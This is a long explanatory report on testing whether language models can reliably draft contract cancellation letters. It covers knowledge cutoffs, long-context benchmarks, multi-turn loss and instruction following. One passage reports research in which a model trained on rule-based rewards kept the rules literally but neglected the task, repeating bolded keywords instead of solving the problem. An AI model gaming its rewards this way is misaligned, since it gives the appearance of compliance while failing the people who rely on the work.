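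Haiku 4.5 had a low hallucination rate and gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5. But when it did answer, it was right only about 42% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-5. It declined more often, which is useful if a person or a search tool can take over, but the answers it gave were no more reliable. The hallucination rate alone doesn't show this because it leaves out the correct answers.

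With a threshold of 99%, the company would do better to have any of these models decline all such questions. The models may do better on ordinary legal questions, because Jackson and colleagues kept only questions that were hard for leading models. They also found that a model's general ability didn't predict its score well, and that the top models in the six fields came from three different developers. If step four needs legal knowledge, the company should look at the results for law.

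Newer models can know more without being more cautious. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported on a test in which models answered factual questions in 41 subjects without looking anything up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones, which can happen when a model declines fewer questions. When Anthropic weighed right answers against wrong ones, Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than Sonnet 5 but lower than the other Claude models tested.

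None of these tests shows whether a model knows about a recent law. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions on which GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% at the time. According to *HalluLens* (2025), each question had to be answerable in 2023 and have an answer that doesn't change over time. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) narrowed the set to 1,000 questions and corrected wrong reference answers, which makes the scores more trustworthy but doesn't extend the questions to more recent facts.

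Other tests also largely leave out recent and private facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes questions that models must answer without search, but only about stable facts that appear in Wikipedia. In AA-Omniscience, fewer than 2% of the questions concern information that first became available in 2025. Stable facts are a sensible choice for test designers, since a test with changing answers would need constant updates. But the company then has to write its own questions about the facts most likely to cause problems.

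### Probing the model's knowledge

Before running step four, the company can check the model's knowledge as follows.

1. List the facts the step needs that are not in the file. A lawyer who does this work can add what she looks up and what a new colleague tends to get wrong.
2. Mark each fact that is recent, rare, local or private.
3. Supply the marked facts if there are only a few of them.
4. Ask the model questions with known answers about the rest.
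5. Supply or look up whatever it gets wrong.

For step four, the list might look like this. All the entries are illustrative.

| Fact | Mark | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| What "automatic renewal" means | None | Asks the model |
| How to count days when a deadline falls on a public holiday | Local | Asks the model, and supplies the rule if it fails |
| Whether notice by email is valid | Local | Asks the model, and supplies the rule if it fails |
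| Legal minimum notice period | Recent, local | Supplies it |
| Supplier's current address | Private, recent | Supplies it from the contract register |

The company can often supply a fact in one line of the instructions, and then it needn't test whether the model knows it. Asking the model questions is more useful when there are too many facts to write down, for example if the 400 contracts fall under the laws of 20 countries.

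The company should ask each question in a new conversation, with search turned off and no contract in the context window. Otherwise the model may get the right answer from the contract or an earlier reply. The company should also ask each question several times, in different words. If the answers vary, as with Kalai's birthday, the model is probably guessing. Identical answers are weaker evidence that the model knows, because a model that learned an outdated rule from thousands of old pages will repeat it every time.

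A few questions should cover laws that changed on known dates, say in early 2024, mid-2025 and early 2026. If the model gets the first right and gives the old rule for the other two, its effective cutoff for this kind of law is probably between the first two dates, even if the developer has published a different one. This method is cruder than that of Cheng and colleagues, but it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, and it tests the answers the company would use.

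At least one question should be about something that doesn't exist. For example, the company could ask what notice period section 12 of the "Supplier Contracts (Notice) Act 2021" requires, after checking that no such Act exists. The model should say that it can't identify the Act. If it gives a number of days, it has made the number up, and it may do the same for a real statute it doesn't know. The company should also ask about real but obscure statutes, to catch a model that rejects every unfamiliar name.

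A wrong answer shows that the company must supply the fact, but a few right answers show little about whether the model knows similar facts. A model that knows only 55% of such facts has a 5% chance of getting five out of five right. A model may also state a rule correctly when asked about it and then fail to apply it while drafting a letter. The questions can therefore rule out relying on the model's memory, but they can't show that step four will succeed. A model's estimate of its own success on a whole task is a separate matter.

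### What search fixes and what it leaves

Search helps most with rare and recent facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model retrieved documents made its answers depend less on how often a fact had appeared in training. With search, the model has to find and read one good page, which is easier than learning the fact from a handful of pages in training.

But the page may be wrong. The old web pages that affect training also turn up in search results, and an outdated guide from a well-known law firm may rank above the text of the new statute. The company can reduce this risk by limiting the search to official sources and asking for the date the rule took effect. Retrieved pages also give the model more text to combine.

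Kalai and colleagues note that training that rewards guessing still does so when a search finds nothing useful, so the model may fill the gap from memory. The finished letter will look the same whether the notice period came from a statute or a guess. If the instructions require the model to quote the passage it relied on, a reviewer can tell the difference by checking that passage.

The model also has to recognise that it should search. A model that learned in training that the minimum notice period is 30 days may find nothing in the contract to suggest that the law has changed. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with a poor sense of its own knowledge may use tools when it doesn't need them and ignore them when it does. They add that a model needs some knowledge to search well, since it has to understand the terms and abbreviations in the question. The company can require a search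 for every fact it has marked as recent or local, rather than leave the decision to the model.

A model may also find or receive the right fact and still not use it. *Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering* (2024), a survey of earlier research, reports that large models may hallucinate because they put what they learned in training ahead of the text in the prompt. It also describes a snowball effect, in which a small early mistake leads to larger ones. In step four, a model that wrongly writes "30 days" may then calculate a deadline and draft a whole letter based on that mistake. The survey covers models from 2024 and earlier, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is now.

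The company can test for this conflict by telling the model, in a few test runs, that the legal minimum is 47 days, a number that no law or contract in the set uses. If the letters for contracts with shorter notice periods use 47 days, the model is relying on the supplied rule. If some use 30 days, it is relying on its memory or on the contract, and the company should state more clearly which source takes priority and run the test again.

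A model can also rely too much on a supplied document. If a supplier's file contains a legal memo from 2023, the model may follow the memo instead of a correct rule it learned in training. The instructions should therefore specify which source to use for each fact, rather than just telling the model to prefer supplied text over memory.

### When the law changes after the cutoff

Suppose the legal minimum notice period for ending a supply contract rose from 30 days to 60 on 1 March 2026. A contract that requires 90 days' notice is unaffected, but a company whose contract requires 30 must now give 60, and it will miss the deadline if it relies on the contract alone.

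Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data end in January 2026, before the change took effect. The data might include the proposal, but they can't show whether the law took effect as planned. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is 30 April 2026, two months after the change, so its training data may include the new rule. Even so, years of older pages that give 30 days will greatly outnumber the pages that give the new rule. The company should supply the rule to either model.

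If the model lacks the knowledge the step requires, it might make a mistake on every contract with a notice period of less than 60 days. Repeated runs won't reveal such a consistent error, and neither will a test if the lawyer who prepared the answers worked from an old guide. If 50 of the 400 contracts are affected and the company misses the deadline on all of them, the renewals will cost it about £1 million.

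The company could let the model search for the rule each time, but 400 searches may return different pages, and somebody would have to check them all. As the same rule applies to every contract, it is cheaper for a lawyer to look it up once and add it to the instructions:

"Since 1 March 2026, the legal minimum notice period has been 60 days. The period that applies is 60 days or the period given in the contract and its amendments, whichever is longer."

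The lawyer should also check whether the new minimum covers contracts signed before March 2026, since new laws often treat existing contracts differently. If it doesn't, the company needs to add another sentence to the instructions and give the model the signing date. The company can then test the rule on contracts with notice periods of 30, 60 and 90 days, and on one signed before the change.

The supplied rule can also go out of date. The company should record when the lawyer last checked it and have someone check it again before the next round of reviews.

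## Checking whether the material fits the model's working memory

According to the record for step four, one supplier's file, a contract with six amendments, is about 70,000 tokens long. Several current models accept a million tokens, so the file fits in their context windows more than ten times over. But the company also needs to know whether the model can combine a clause near the start of the contract with an amendment 50,000 tokens later, and it can't learn that from the size of the window.

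### How a model draws on earlier text

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. A calculation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to this list, in four steps:

1. From each token's list, the model computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at this point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information the token offers, and the value holds the information itself.
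2. The model compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far. The closer the match, the higher the score.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It averages the values according to these weights and adds the result to the newest token's list.

The model does this many times in parallel in each of dozens of layers. It then uses the newest token's final list to compute the probabilities for the next token. If the model has just written "The notice period is", the tokens of the clause in force should get high weights, which makes the right number probable.

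With s for a token's score and n for the number of tokens so far, the usual formula for the weights is:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The weights add up to 1, so each token's weight depends on the scores of all the others. If one useful token scores 10 and the rest score 0, it gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 others but only 24% among 70,000. A single similar passage can also lower its weight. If a token from an outdated notice clause scores 10 as well, the useful token gets only 49%, even among 1,000 others. Real models can do much better, because training can push the scores of useful tokens far above the rest.

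In most language models, attention also works only backward, toward earlier text. The model processes the notice clause in the main contract before it reaches the amendment that changes the clause, so its representation of the clause can't reflect the change. The model has to make the connection later, when it processes the amendment or writes the answer.

The context window limits how many tokens can take part in this calculation. A developer that advertises a million tokens promises that the model will accept that much text, but not that it will give the right passage enough weight. Longer text also takes more work to process. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured the delay before a model starts to answer. In two GPT-5.6 models, each extra block of text added more delay than the one before, while in two Claude models each block added a nearly constant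 delay. These measurements help a company plan waiting times, but they don't show which model uses the text better.

### Finding a passage that shares no words with the question

Early tests hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long, irrelevant text (the "haystack") and asked the model about it. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. RULER (2024) added several kinds of needle and other artificial tasks. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argued that a needle unrelated to the surrounding text is easy to find, and that such tasks are a poor guide to real work.

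Needles in these tests also tend to share words with the question. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this overlap in *NoLiMa*. One of their needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with the city. A harder version replaces Dresden with the state of Saxony, so the model has to make two connections.

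Modarressi and colleagues wrote 58 pairs of questions and needles and built haystacks from snippets of ten books. They removed passages that might distract the model or suggest another answer. At each text length, they put every needle at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, which gave 7,540 tests. They defined a model's effective length as the longest text on which it kept at least 85% of its score on short texts. The table shows four of the 12 models.

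| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Score on short texts | Score at 32,000 tokens | Effective length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 99.3% | 69.7% | 8,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 87.6% | 29.8% | 4,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 94.5% | 43.2% | 2,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,000,000 | 92.6% | 48.2% | 2,000 |

At 32,000 tokens, ten of the 12 models scored no more than half of what they scored on short texts. Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of 32,000 tokens on RULER, 16 times its effective length on this test. The lack of word overlap between question and needle explains much of the difference. When Modarressi and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B directly about the words in the needle, it was right 98.5% of the time at 32,000 tokens. It scored 56.2% on questions that needed one connection and 25.9% on those that needed two.

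Irrelevant text that shares words with the question makes the task harder. Adding one irrelevant sentence that contained the question's key word cut GPT-4o's effective length from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. In a contract file, the relevant passage can easily lack the question's words while an irrelevant one contains them. An amendment to the notice period might read "In clause 14.2, replace 90 with 120", while a superseded clause has the heading "Notice period".

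The needle's position mattered mostly in the simpler questions, where scores dipped when it was in the middle of a long text. In the two-connection questions, scores fell as the text got longer, even when the needle stayed the same distance from the end, so moving the key document to the end of the file may not be enough. Models also did worse when the opera house came before Yuki's name in the sentence, probably because attention runs in one direction and the model had not yet reached the name when it processed "Semper Opera House".

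Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better but still failed on long texts. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's o1 scored 99.9% on short texts and 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. Developers have since replaced all of these models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) shows that the weakness persists in small open models. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. This result matters to a company that plans to run a small model on its own computers, but it provides little evidence about the largest models.

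### When the model finds the passage and still fails

A model can also have the right passage and fail to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant essays between the facts and the question in short mathematics, general knowledge and programming problems. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question, and counted only word-for-word matches as correct.

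At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as in the short versions. But its accuracy in solving them fell by 24%. The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell on every task, by at least 7% at 30,000 spaces.

Du and colleagues then blocked attention to the filler, so it could affect the model only by increasing the distance between the facts and the question. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 blocked tokens. They link this drop to training, which gives models more practice with some positions in a text than with others.

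Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o got every sum right, though its score on school mathematics problems fell from 87.8% to 80.8%. Gemini 2.0's score on the same problems rose by about six points. Du and colleagues did not check whether the commercial models could recite the facts, because these models sometimes refused to. The evidence that length alone lowers accuracy is therefore strongest for two small models that are now old.

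Their remedy is easy to try with any model. They asked the model to copy out the relevant facts, then gave it only those facts and the question in a new, short prompt. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised the score of Mistral's 7B model on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained four points on one of RULER's question sets at 32,000 tokens. The method depends on the model copying out everything that matters, since anything it leaves out can't affect the answer.

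### When an old value competes with the current one

A supplier's file may give several notice periods, only one of which is in force. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, studied this competition between outdated and current values with a test from the psychology of human memory. They mixed updates to 46 labelled items into a single stream, then asked models for the latest value of each item. For example, the item "visual art" might change from "Braque" to "Pollock" to "Basquiat".

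Wang and Sun varied the number of updates per item from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. It declined more slowly in larger models, while context window size made no significant difference. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the latest one. With more updates, models gave much older values and eventually values that had never appeared.

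Longer streams also contain more text, so in another experiment Wang and Sun kept the length fixed and varied only the number of items they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two items, but less than 5% of its answers were right when it had to report all 46. Asking for fewer items at once can therefore help even if the file stays the same.

Telling a model to forget the earlier values raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates. It also made errors cluster around the place where the instruction appeared. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a question about the values so far and an invented answer, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it had with 30 to 45. Reasoning helped in only one of the four pairs of models they compared.

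Six amendments can replace a notice period at most six times, far fewer than the hundreds of updates at which these models failed. The medium-sized and large models had perfect accuracy at three updates. But when interference was low, the typical mistake was to give a value that had just been replaced, which in a cancellation letter would be the notice period from the previous amendment. Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025, so the company should check how a newer model does.

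### How 2026 models score on long inputs

Developers now often report a test called MRCR. The model receives a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and must reproduce the answer to one of them, say the third. The test therefore measures how well the model both handles long input and tells similar passages apart.

The table gives scores for the version with eight similar requests, at or near a million tokens. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI, and those for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 from a blog post by the software vendor CodingFleet. The rest come from the March 2026 survey *Long Context Benchmarks*.

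| Model | Input length (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 million | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 million | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

In March, the scores of three models with the same advertised window differed by more than 50 points. A newer model can also do worse than an older one. Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6. But this weakness has almost disappeared in the best models. Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, several times the length of a supplier's file. OpenAI reports the best score from any level of reasoning effort, so a company that uses a cheaper setting may get worse results.

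MRCR tests whether a model can find and copy a passage when the request names what to look for. It doesn't test the indirect connections in NoLiMa. GraphWalks comes closer to testing whether a model can combine information. It fills the window with links between points, then asks which points can be reached from a given one, or which points lead to it. According to CodingFleet, at a million tokens GPT-5.5 scored 45.4% on the first kind of question and 58.5% on the second, while Opus 4.6 scored about 40% and 72.0%. These figures are second-hand, and they come from models that have since been replaced, tested at 14 times the length of the supplier's file. Still, they suggest that models are improving more slowly at combining many scattered items than at finding one.

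There is little independent evidence about the newest models. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and Chroma sells a database that helps companies send models less text. A leading 2026 model will probably find a passage in a 70,000-token file if the question uses the same words as the passage. There is more reason to test whether it catches amendments that change a clause without naming the clause's subject, and whether it can answer questions that depend on several passages.

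### Long conversations

Suppose a manager asks for a cancellation letter, mentions an amendment two messages later and then adds that the supplier has moved. The conversation may take up only a few hundred tokens, but the model can still do worse than if it had received all of this in the first message.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 models do a task when the instruction is spread over several messages. They split 600 instructions, covering six kinds of task, into pieces, and another model, playing the user, revealed at most one piece per message. They ran each combination of model and instruction ten times. On average, scores were 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once. When the model got all the pieces together in a single list, it kept about 95% of its original score, so the rewording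 from splitting the instructions was not the main cause of the drop.

The models could often still do the tasks, but they became much less dependable. Laban and colleagues compared each model's good and bad runs, defined as the 90th and 10th percentiles of its scores on an instruction. When instructions came in pieces instead of all at once, the good runs were only 16% worse on average, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. With randomness at its lowest setting, GPT-4o's gap was about 3 points for full instructions and about 32 for instructions in pieces.

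In the conversations, this happened when models guessed at missing details, gave a complete answer too early and then built on that answer when the real details arrived. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. The two reasoning models did no better than the others. Their replies were longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

Repeating the information recovered part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it received the full instructions at once and 59.1% when it received them in pieces. It scored 76.6% when a final message restated everything, and 65.3% when each new message restated all the earlier pieces. Neither method closed the gap, possibly because the wrong answers were still in the conversation. Starting a new conversation with the complete instructions leaves those answers out.

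Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the main problem is a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than a lack of capability. They report that closing this gap greatly reduces the loss. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at taking in new requirements without losing track of the original task, though this is a developer's account of its own product. Under either explanation, the company that needs the letter can avoid much of the problem by collecting all the facts before asking for it.

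### Long runs and repeated errors

A model that works through many contracts in one session also has its own earlier answers in the context window. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested what happens when some of those answers are wrong. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

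All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. This is partly because a small chance of error on each turn adds up, but accuracy on individual turns also fell as the session went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect when the history was fully correct, so length alone caused them little trouble. They made more errors when the history contained more. A likely reason is that a model trained to continue a text will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

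With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120.

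This is consistent with the failure of reasoning models in Laban and colleagues' conversations. Each turn of the addition task contains a complete instruction, so the model can safely ignore its earlier answers, whereas in the conversations it had to combine facts from several messages and separate them from its own guesses. Sinha and colleagues also caution that their task is artificial, and that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real tasks.

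For models without reasoning, removing earlier turns reduced the effect, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully eliminate it. The company should therefore review each contract in a new conversation, whichever kind of model it uses. This also keeps the model from confusing one supplier's notice period with another's.

### What summaries leave out

Together, the company's 400 files come to about 28 million tokens, far more than any window in the table holds. When a session outgrows the window, many products replace the older text with a summary, a process developers call compaction. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. In a contract review, the summary might keep "notice period 120 days" but drop the requirement to send notice by registered post.

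Repeated summaries make this worse. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, it has only a 59% chance of surviving five. The model may also treat the summary as complete and not reread the contract.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced another method as an experimental feature in Codex, its tool for programming and other long tasks. The model can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the text of earlier windows, including details it left out of the notes. Like web search, this still depends on the model detecting that information is missing.

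The company can test compaction by writing ten questions about details in a file. It asks them before the software makes a summary, then asks them again afterwards in a copy of the session. If the model gets ten right before and seven right after, the summaries lose too much detail for this work. The company should then store exact clauses in a separate file and have the model read that file when it needs them.

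### Testing working memory for a step

To check whether a model can use all the material for a step, the company can proceed as follows.

1. Count the tokens in the file, the instructions and any search results, using the counter for the model in question, because models divide text into tokens differently. Leave room for the answer and any reasoning.
2. Count the separate passages the model must combine, and the outdated passages that compete with them.
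3. Plant a known fact at several positions in real files, in words that the question doesn't use.
4. Ask the same question about the full file and about a short version with only the relevant passages.
5. If accuracy drops on the full file, split the material or keep external notes, and test again.

For the third item, the company could take 50 contracts and add a sentence to each that changes the number in the notice clause to 83, with a later effective date than any real amendment. The sentence should give the clause number and leave out the word "notice". Ten files would have it near the beginning, ten near the end and the rest at three positions in between. The short version of each file would contain the notice clause, the relevant definitions, the older amendments to the clause and the added sentence. The results might look like this (all numbers are invented).

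| Position of the planted sentence | Right on the short version | Right on the full file |
|---|---|---|
| Near the beginning | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| One quarter in | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Three quarters in | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Near the end | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | 49 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

Suppose the model got nine contracts right only in the short version and one right only in the full file. If length made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the longer input probably reduces accuracy. The evidence about position is weaker, because ten files per position are too few to show that the model does worse in the middle than at the beginning. A test of this size can also easily miss a small drop in accuracy, and even one percentage point would be too much for a step that must succeed 99.5% of the time.

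If a model also fails on the short version, it has a different problem, such as missing knowledge or poor date arithmetic, that splitting the material further won't fix.

The company should also ask the model to quote the passages it relied on. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa so that models must cite their evidence as well as answer, and one version adds a second fact that conflicts with general knowledge. In the contract test, a model that quotes only the old clause probably didn't find the amendment or didn't connect it to the clause. If it quotes both but still applies the old number, it found the amendment but didn't use it, so the company should state more clearly that later amendments take priority.

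### A notice clause changed by later amendments

In one supplier's file, clause 14.2 of the main contract requires 90 days' notice before the end of the contract year, which page two defines as 31 December. The third amendment reads "In clause 14.2, replace 90 with 120". The fifth moves the end of the contract year to 30 June. To find the 2027 deadline, the model has to combine all four passages, two of which are partly out of date. The legal minimum notice is 60 days, so it doesn't affect the deadline.

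The company can tell from the deadline in the letter which amendments the model used.

| Amendments the model applied | Last day to give notice in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 October |
| Third only | 2 September |
| Fifth only | 1 April |
| Both | 2 March |

All three wrong dates are too late, so using any of them would let the contract renew for a year. The letter would look equally convincing in each case.

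If the full file causes such errors, the company can split step four. The model first reads the main contract and copies out every clause on notice, renewal and the contract year, with its number. It then reads each amendment separately and copies out every change to those clauses or definitions. The model then drafts the letter in a new conversation that contains only these extracts, perhaps 1,500 tokens in all. Du and colleagues used the same remedy.

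Splitting the material carelessly could make the results worse. If the model reads the third amendment alone and looks for changes to the notice period, it could miss a change to clause 14.2, because only the main contract shows that this clause concerns notice. The company must therefore give the model a list of the relevant clauses from the main contract, or ask it to copy every change. The company should also compare the extracts from some files with a lawyer's list, because a missing extract will spoil every later step.

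For the remaining steps, the company can keep the results in a short table outside the conversation, with entries such as "Notice period: 120 days; clause 14.2 as changed by amendment three". When a value changes, the model should replace the old entry rather than add a new one below it, so that it doesn't confuse the old value with the current one. The old values can go into a separate file for anyone who needs to check the history.

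## Checking whether the model will follow the instructions

A model can get the law right and find every amendment but still write a letter the company can't send. The letter might be two pages long, or give the supplier a reason for the cancellation that the manager wanted to keep private. The record for step four lists twelve drafting rules, and the company needs to know how reliably the model follows them.

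"Steerability" covers several abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another:

- It obeys explicit rules, such as "use no more than 250 words".
- It changes a quality by the amount requested, for example by making a letter slightly more formal without also making it longer.
- It gives the same result for instructions that mean the same thing.
- It stays within what the user authorised, for example by drafting a letter without sending it.

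### How training produces obedience

A base model given the line "Draft a cancellation letter" may continue with another office task, as if the line came from a to-do list. Later training on instructions and on people's choices between answers makes a helpful response the most likely continuation.

Neither method checks whether an answer kept each rule. If a program can check a rule, developers can use a third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model writes 16 answers to a request that includes one or more rules. A short program scores each answer by the rules it kept, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable.

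Pyatkin and colleagues tested whether models that learn to follow familiar rules also follow new ones. The most popular test, IFEval, uses 25 kinds of rule, and many models, including some very small ones, score over 80% on it. Their test, IFBench, has 300 prompts with 58 new kinds of rule, such as including two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Newer models may do much better, but a company with unusual rules still can't rely on a model's high score on common ones.

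Training on rules can also make a model follow an instruction literally but neglect its purpose. The table shows results for a small model before and after such training. AlpacaEval 2 uses another model to judge the general quality of answers.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on rules | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewards for keeping rules | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
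| Rewards for keeping rules and for general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

When the model was rewarded only for following rules, it followed more of them but gave worse answers. In one example, the task was to work out the best price for a flower shop, using certain keywords and at least six highlighted sections. An overtrained model kept repeating the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem.

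To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second score for general quality. An answer that earned a reward for following the rules gained a point if its quality was above a threshold and lost half a point if it wasn't. This restored most of the lost quality but undid much of the improvement in following the rules.

### Keeping many rules at once

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) describes IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 specified words, each counted as one instruction. Of the 20 models tested, from seven developers, the best included 68% of the words when there were 500. Models also tended to follow instructions near the start of the list more often than later ones.

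*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a blog post from Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reports a rerun of the test a year later, in May 2026. The leading models now included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list into the thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at most lengths up to 5,000. Beyond 5,000, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

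Including a given word is about the easiest rule to keep, and Arize warns that the result doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on a harder mix of 10 to 160 rules, such as word counts, forbidden words, exact opening text and the number of paragraphs. With 80 rules, no model produced a single response that kept them all.

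Eliav ran each model 160 times at each number of rules. With 80 rules, a model that kept each rule 97% of the time, and whose failures were independent, would have produced about 14 perfect responses. Either the models kept some rules less often than that, or some of the rules were hard to satisfy together. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

Eliav counts responses that follow every rule, while IFScale counts the share of rules followed. The company cares whether each letter follows every rule, so it needs a measure like Eliav's. If a model follows each of the twelve drafting rules 98% of the time instead of 99%, the share of letters that follow all twelve falls from about 89% to about 78% (0.98^12). At 98%, about 86 of 400 letters would break at least one rule.

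This calculation assumes that failures are independent, and there is evidence that they nearly are. Vasileva (*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, 2026) gave 14 models up to twelve rules at a time from a set of 30 and checked every answer with a program. For each pair of rules, she measured how strongly failing one was associated with failing the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.017, and 87% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The models became unreliable beyond five or six rules.

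Performance fell steeply as the number of rules rose, then levelled off at about 16%. It would have kept falling if the rules failed independently at a constant rate, so multiplying the rules' success rates gives only an approximation. As rules were added, compliance with rules about how parts of a text relate to each other fell 2.4 times as fast as compliance with rules about words. How hard a rule was on its own didn't predict how quickly compliance with it fell, so the company should test each drafting rule with the other eleven in place.

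*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the decline to specific pairs of rules that conflict. The two findings are compatible if most pairs are harmless and a few clash. In Vasileva's data, 13% of pairs fell outside the narrow range around zero. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, few enough for a lawyer to check for conflicts. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* also found that restructuring the prompt helped the weakest model follow 11 percentage points more of its instructions but made almost no difference to strong ones.

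Success can vary widely from rule to rule. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o on one rule at a time. The model always followed a ban on commas, but it kept to a required number of sentences only 73% of the time and to a specific number of characters only 62%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may count better. But an average over all rules would hide this kind of weakness in any model.

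### Changing one quality without changing others

A program can check a word limit, but "make this slightly more formal" has no obvious pass mark. To measure how well a model follows such requests, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, scored texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They treated a rewrite request as a move from the text's original position on these four scales to a target position. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the target and the rewritten text's position.

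Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the direction of the request, and orthogonality measures movement in other directions:

- miscalibration = distance short of or past the target, along the requested direction / distance requested
- orthogonality = distance moved at right angles to the requested direction / total distance moved

Suppose the company asks for a letter that is 0.4 shorter and equally formal, and the model makes it 0.3 shorter and 0.4 less formal. The change in length is 0.1 too small, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The text moved √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 in total, and it moved 0.4 at right angles to the request, so orthogonality is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41.

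In the main experiment, Chang and colleagues set 32 targets for each of 64 texts, which included news articles and passages from novels. Each request asked for changes to three of the four qualities, using words such as "slightly" and "much" to indicate the amount. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random positions.

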